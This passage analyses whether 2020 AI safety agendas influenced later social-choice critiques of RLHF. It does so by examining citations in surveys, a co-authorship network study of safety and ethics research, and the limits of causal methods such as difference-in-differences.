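Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divide RLHF's problems into "tractable" ones, which better methods could solve, and "fundamental" ones, which require something other than RLHF. One problem they list as fundamental is that "a single reward function cannot represent a diverse society of humans". In three earlier projects, the people who judged answers had agreed with one another, or with the researchers, only 63 to 77 percent of the time. The judges were also not representative of humanity. OpenAI reported that about half of its evaluators were Filipino or Bangladeshi, and about half were aged 25 to 34.

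Casper and colleagues recommend in their survey that RLHF be studied through social choice theory. They compare RLHF to democracy, which also fails to satisfy everyone but tends to be accepted more readily than the alternatives. Sorensen and colleagues, Mishra, Conitzer and colleagues, and Dai and Fleisig all cite the survey.

In an appendix, Casper and colleagues explain why they put each problem in its category. Their explanation for the problem of a diverse society begins with the word "Trivial" and describes the problem as a limitation of alignment in general, not of RLHF in particular. If specialists already found the point obvious by mid-2023, a later paper making the same point may not have needed to get it from anyone.

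Several of these papers also cite work on voting. In 2018 Ritesh Noothigattu, Ariel Procaccia and others used the Moral Machine, a website where people judged dilemmas for self-driving cars, to build a system that learns each voter's preferences from pairwise comparisons and then decides as a vote among them would. Mishra cites that paper, as do Casper and colleagues, while Ge and colleagues cite the 2020 paper on voting conditions and pairwise comparisons. Procaccia co-wrote all three voting papers, from 2018, 2020 and 2024. This chain of citations therefore links work from before the 2020 documents to the social-choice critiques of RLHF without including any of those documents.

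The table counts citations in the 14 later papers with a full search of the reference list.

| Work | Later papers that cite it | What it offers on serving many people |
|---|---|---|
| Gabriel, 2020 | at least 4 (Sorensen, Mishra, Conitzer, Zhi-Xuan) | a reason to seek fair principles instead of true ones |
| Casper and colleagues, 2023 | at least 4 (Sorensen, Mishra, Conitzer, Dai and Fleisig) | the case against a single reward function |
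| Noothigattu and others, 2018 and 2020 | at least 2 (Mishra, Ge) | voting rules for pairwise comparisons |
| July assistance game paper, 2020 | 2 (Siththaranjan, Zhi-Xuan) | a robot that several people may mislead |
| ARCHES, 2020 | 1 (Zhi-Xuan) | delegation by committees, and shared control |
| *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, 2020 | 1 (Zhi-Xuan) | cooperation among agents with separate interests |

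Four papers cite Gabriel and two cite the July paper. That difference is small, and who did the citing matters more. Both teams that cite the July paper had a member who had worked with its authors at Berkeley, whereas Gabriel wrote none of the papers that cite him.

### Do the surveys lead back to 2020?

Four of the later papers cite the RLHF survey by Casper and colleagues, which cites ARCHES. But Casper and colleagues mention ARCHES only once, in a sentence that lists four overviews of strategies for building safer AI, and they say nothing there about committees, delegation or people who disagree. A reader who followed the reference would find the multi/single chapter, but nothing in the survey would suggest looking for it.

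None of the survey's more than 260 references is to the cooperative AI agenda or to either multi-principal paper. The survey does cite Dafoe's 2018 agenda on AI governance and a paper Critch co-wrote on why optimal agents tend to seek power. The absence of the assistance game papers is surprising because the survey discusses social choice in one paragraph and assistance games in the next, but covers only assistance games with one human. The December paper had connected those two subjects, and Hadfield-Menell, who co-wrote it, was one of the survey's advisors.

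Ji, Qiu and colleagues' *AI Alignment* (2023), a long survey led from Peking University, provides a much better route, since it draws on all three lines of work from 2020. Its February 2024 version cites *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* for the four capabilities, and ARCHES for several points, including the danger that systems that look harmless alone may do damage together. It also mentions the extension of assistance games to several humans, which it matches to "multi/single delegation" in ARCHES, and adds that the humans' differing objectives make social choice methods necessary. It cites the extension as "Fickinger et al., 2020", which could mean either the July or the December paper.

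That passage contains the distinctive ARCHES label and connects it to social choice, so a paper that took the idea from there would be drawing indirectly on the 2020 documents. But the passage comes at the end of a subsection on assistance games, where someone interested in RLHF might not look. In the part of the survey on combining preferences in RLHF, Ji and colleagues credit a 2023 proposal by Jan Leike and the work of the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that experiments with public input into AI. They cite ARCHES nearby only as a source of research topics on social complexity.

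Tianyi Qiu, one of the survey's four lead authors, certainly knew the passage, but his later 2024 paper on representative social choice cites none of the 2020 documents. Most likely he didn't need them, because voting theory and learning theory gave him the tools to prove theorems about samples of opinion. His case counts against reading an empty row in the table as ignorance of the documents, but it also suggests that people who knew them found little in them to build on.

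### The gap between safety and ethics research

The safety agendas may also go uncited because they and the pluralism papers have different communities of readers. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, tried to measure the distance between AI safety, which they associate with control and catastrophic risk, and AI ethics, which they associate with fairness and present harms.

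They began with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They kept the 6,442 that contained at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords and that a language model then judged relevant. A paper with only safety keywords counted as pure safety (2,874 papers), one with only ethics keywords as pure ethics (2,959), and the other 609 as mixed. They classified authors the same way, by combining the scores of their papers, and linked co-authors. To keep the network dense enough to analyse, they dropped everyone with a single paper, which left 4,564 of 20,690 authors.

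Their headline result is a "homophily" of 83.1 percent, meaning that 83.1 percent of the links join two people from the same field. The figure is 73.5 percent for safety authors alone and 68.2 percent for ethics authors. The total can be higher than both of its parts if every link to a mixed author is left out. There are then about 2.8 links within safety and 2.1 within ethics for each link between the fields, and $4.9/5.9$ is 83 percent. But mixed authors make up 51 percent of the network, so the result describes the people who work purely on one side and gives little information about the half who have done some of both.

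The pure authors are more separated by field than chance would produce. If the 1,233 safety authors and 1,003 ethics authors had paired up at random, only about half of their links would have stayed within a field. The evidence that a few people connect the two fields is weaker. The best-connected 1 percent of authors lie on 58.0 percent of the shortest paths between safety and ethics, but the figure was still 52.9 percent when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels at random. Most of that concentration arises because some people write with many others.

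The study has other limits as an explanation for the missing citations. It measures co-authorship rather than citations, and Roytburg and Miller say that it does not capture intellectual influence. They also exclude preprints, the form in which ARCHES and the cooperative AI agenda circulated. The reference lists don't divide neatly into camps either. Sorensen and colleagues cite the RLHF survey, which came largely from safety researchers, and Russell was one of Conitzer's co-authors. Researchers on pluralism do cite safety work when it is about RLHF. The 2020 documents' focus on committees and robots probably did more to keep them out of the reference lists than the community they came from.

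### The case for independent origin

The main argument that these papers would exist anyway is that RLHF made the problem obvious. In 2020 few people outside research laboratories had used a system trained this way. By mid-2023, Casper and colleagues described RLHF as the central method for adapting the best language models, and very large numbers of people were using models trained on pooled comparisons. The developers' own reports showed that annotators often disagreed, so somebody was bound to ask whose preferences the models had learned.

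The timing fits this account. Ge and colleagues report that many "independent, concurrent papers" on the subject appeared within about eight months. Those papers could still share an older source, including the 2020 documents, but the gap before 2023 is stronger evidence. If the agendas had prompted this work, a good deal of it should have appeared in 2021 and 2022, but the papers here come mostly from late 2023 onward. Even Hadfield-Menell, who had worked on the problem of several principals since 2020, released his first two papers on its RLHF version only in 2023.

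Work on aligning one AI with many people also predates 2020. Gabriel cites Seth Baum's 2017 article on social choice in AI ethics, Peter Eckersley's 2018 paper on impossibility theorems in value alignment, and Mahendra Prasad's 2018 chapter on social choice. A researcher looking for earlier work would still have found these without the four documents.

Some of the 2020 authors joined later papers, and safety funders supported some of that work. This is weak evidence that the 2020 work prepared people and money for a quick response once RLHF spread, because these people and funders came before the documents. By the end of 2016, Hadfield-Menell and Russell had introduced assistance games and Russell's centre had its founding grant. Without the four documents, the same people would still have been at Berkeley with much the same interests.

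The Cooperative AI Foundation is the exception, since it grew out of the 2020 agenda. But the paper by Hollender and Kraiczy that acknowledges the foundation extends a result by Ge and colleagues, who did not depend on the foundation's money. The foundation may have made the extension appear sooner or go further, but it did not create the problem.

A stronger version of the argument rests on the RLHF survey, which several of the later papers cite. Two of the 2020 authors, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, advised on it and may have made sure that it covered the problem of a diverse society. But Stephen Casper and Xander Davies were its central writers, and that passage mostly cites recent studies of disagreement among annotators. Nobody outside the team can tell who proposed the passage, so asking the team would settle more than reading more references.

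### Why a causal study would not settle it

Economists who study science have a standard method, difference-in-differences, for estimating how an event affected later research. Pierre Azoulay and colleagues, for example, compared research areas where a leading life scientist had died early with similar areas where none had. The similar areas show what would probably have happened without the death.

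For the 2020 documents, a researcher could take older articles on voting and bargaining that the documents cite, and match each one with a similar article that they don't cite. The next step is to count how often AI papers cite both sets before and after 2020. The estimated effect is

$$(T_{\text{after}} - T_{\text{before}}) - (C_{\text{after}} - C_{\text{before}}),$$

where $T$ counts citations of the articles in the 2020 documents and $C$ counts citations of the comparison articles. Suppose that $T$ rises from 4 to 10 and $C$ from 6 to 9. Citations of the comparison articles rose by 3 without any help, so the estimate credits the documents with $6 - 3 = 3$ extra citations.

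These numbers are too small to distinguish an effect from chance. Counts of rare, independent events typically vary by about their square root, so the typical error here is $\sqrt{4+10+6+9}$, or about 5.4. The true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about −8 to +14. All four counts would have to be roughly 13 times larger for the same pattern to stand out from chance. The 14 later papers contain only four citations of 2020 documents in total.

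The method also assumes that both sets of articles would have followed the same trend without the event, and more data would not remove this difficulty. RLHF breaks the assumption, because once it spread, people who worried about pooled preferences would have turned to Arrow and Gibbard whether or not a 2020 document had cited them. Gabriel's article also came out in 2020, so comparing the years before and after could not separate its effect from that of ARCHES.

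The effect of funding could be tested more cleanly. Funders often rank applicants, and those just above the cut-off should be much like those just below it, apart from having the grant. Comparing what the two groups later published would show what the grants added. But this would require the funders' private rankings, and with only a few grants in this area, the sample would again be too small.
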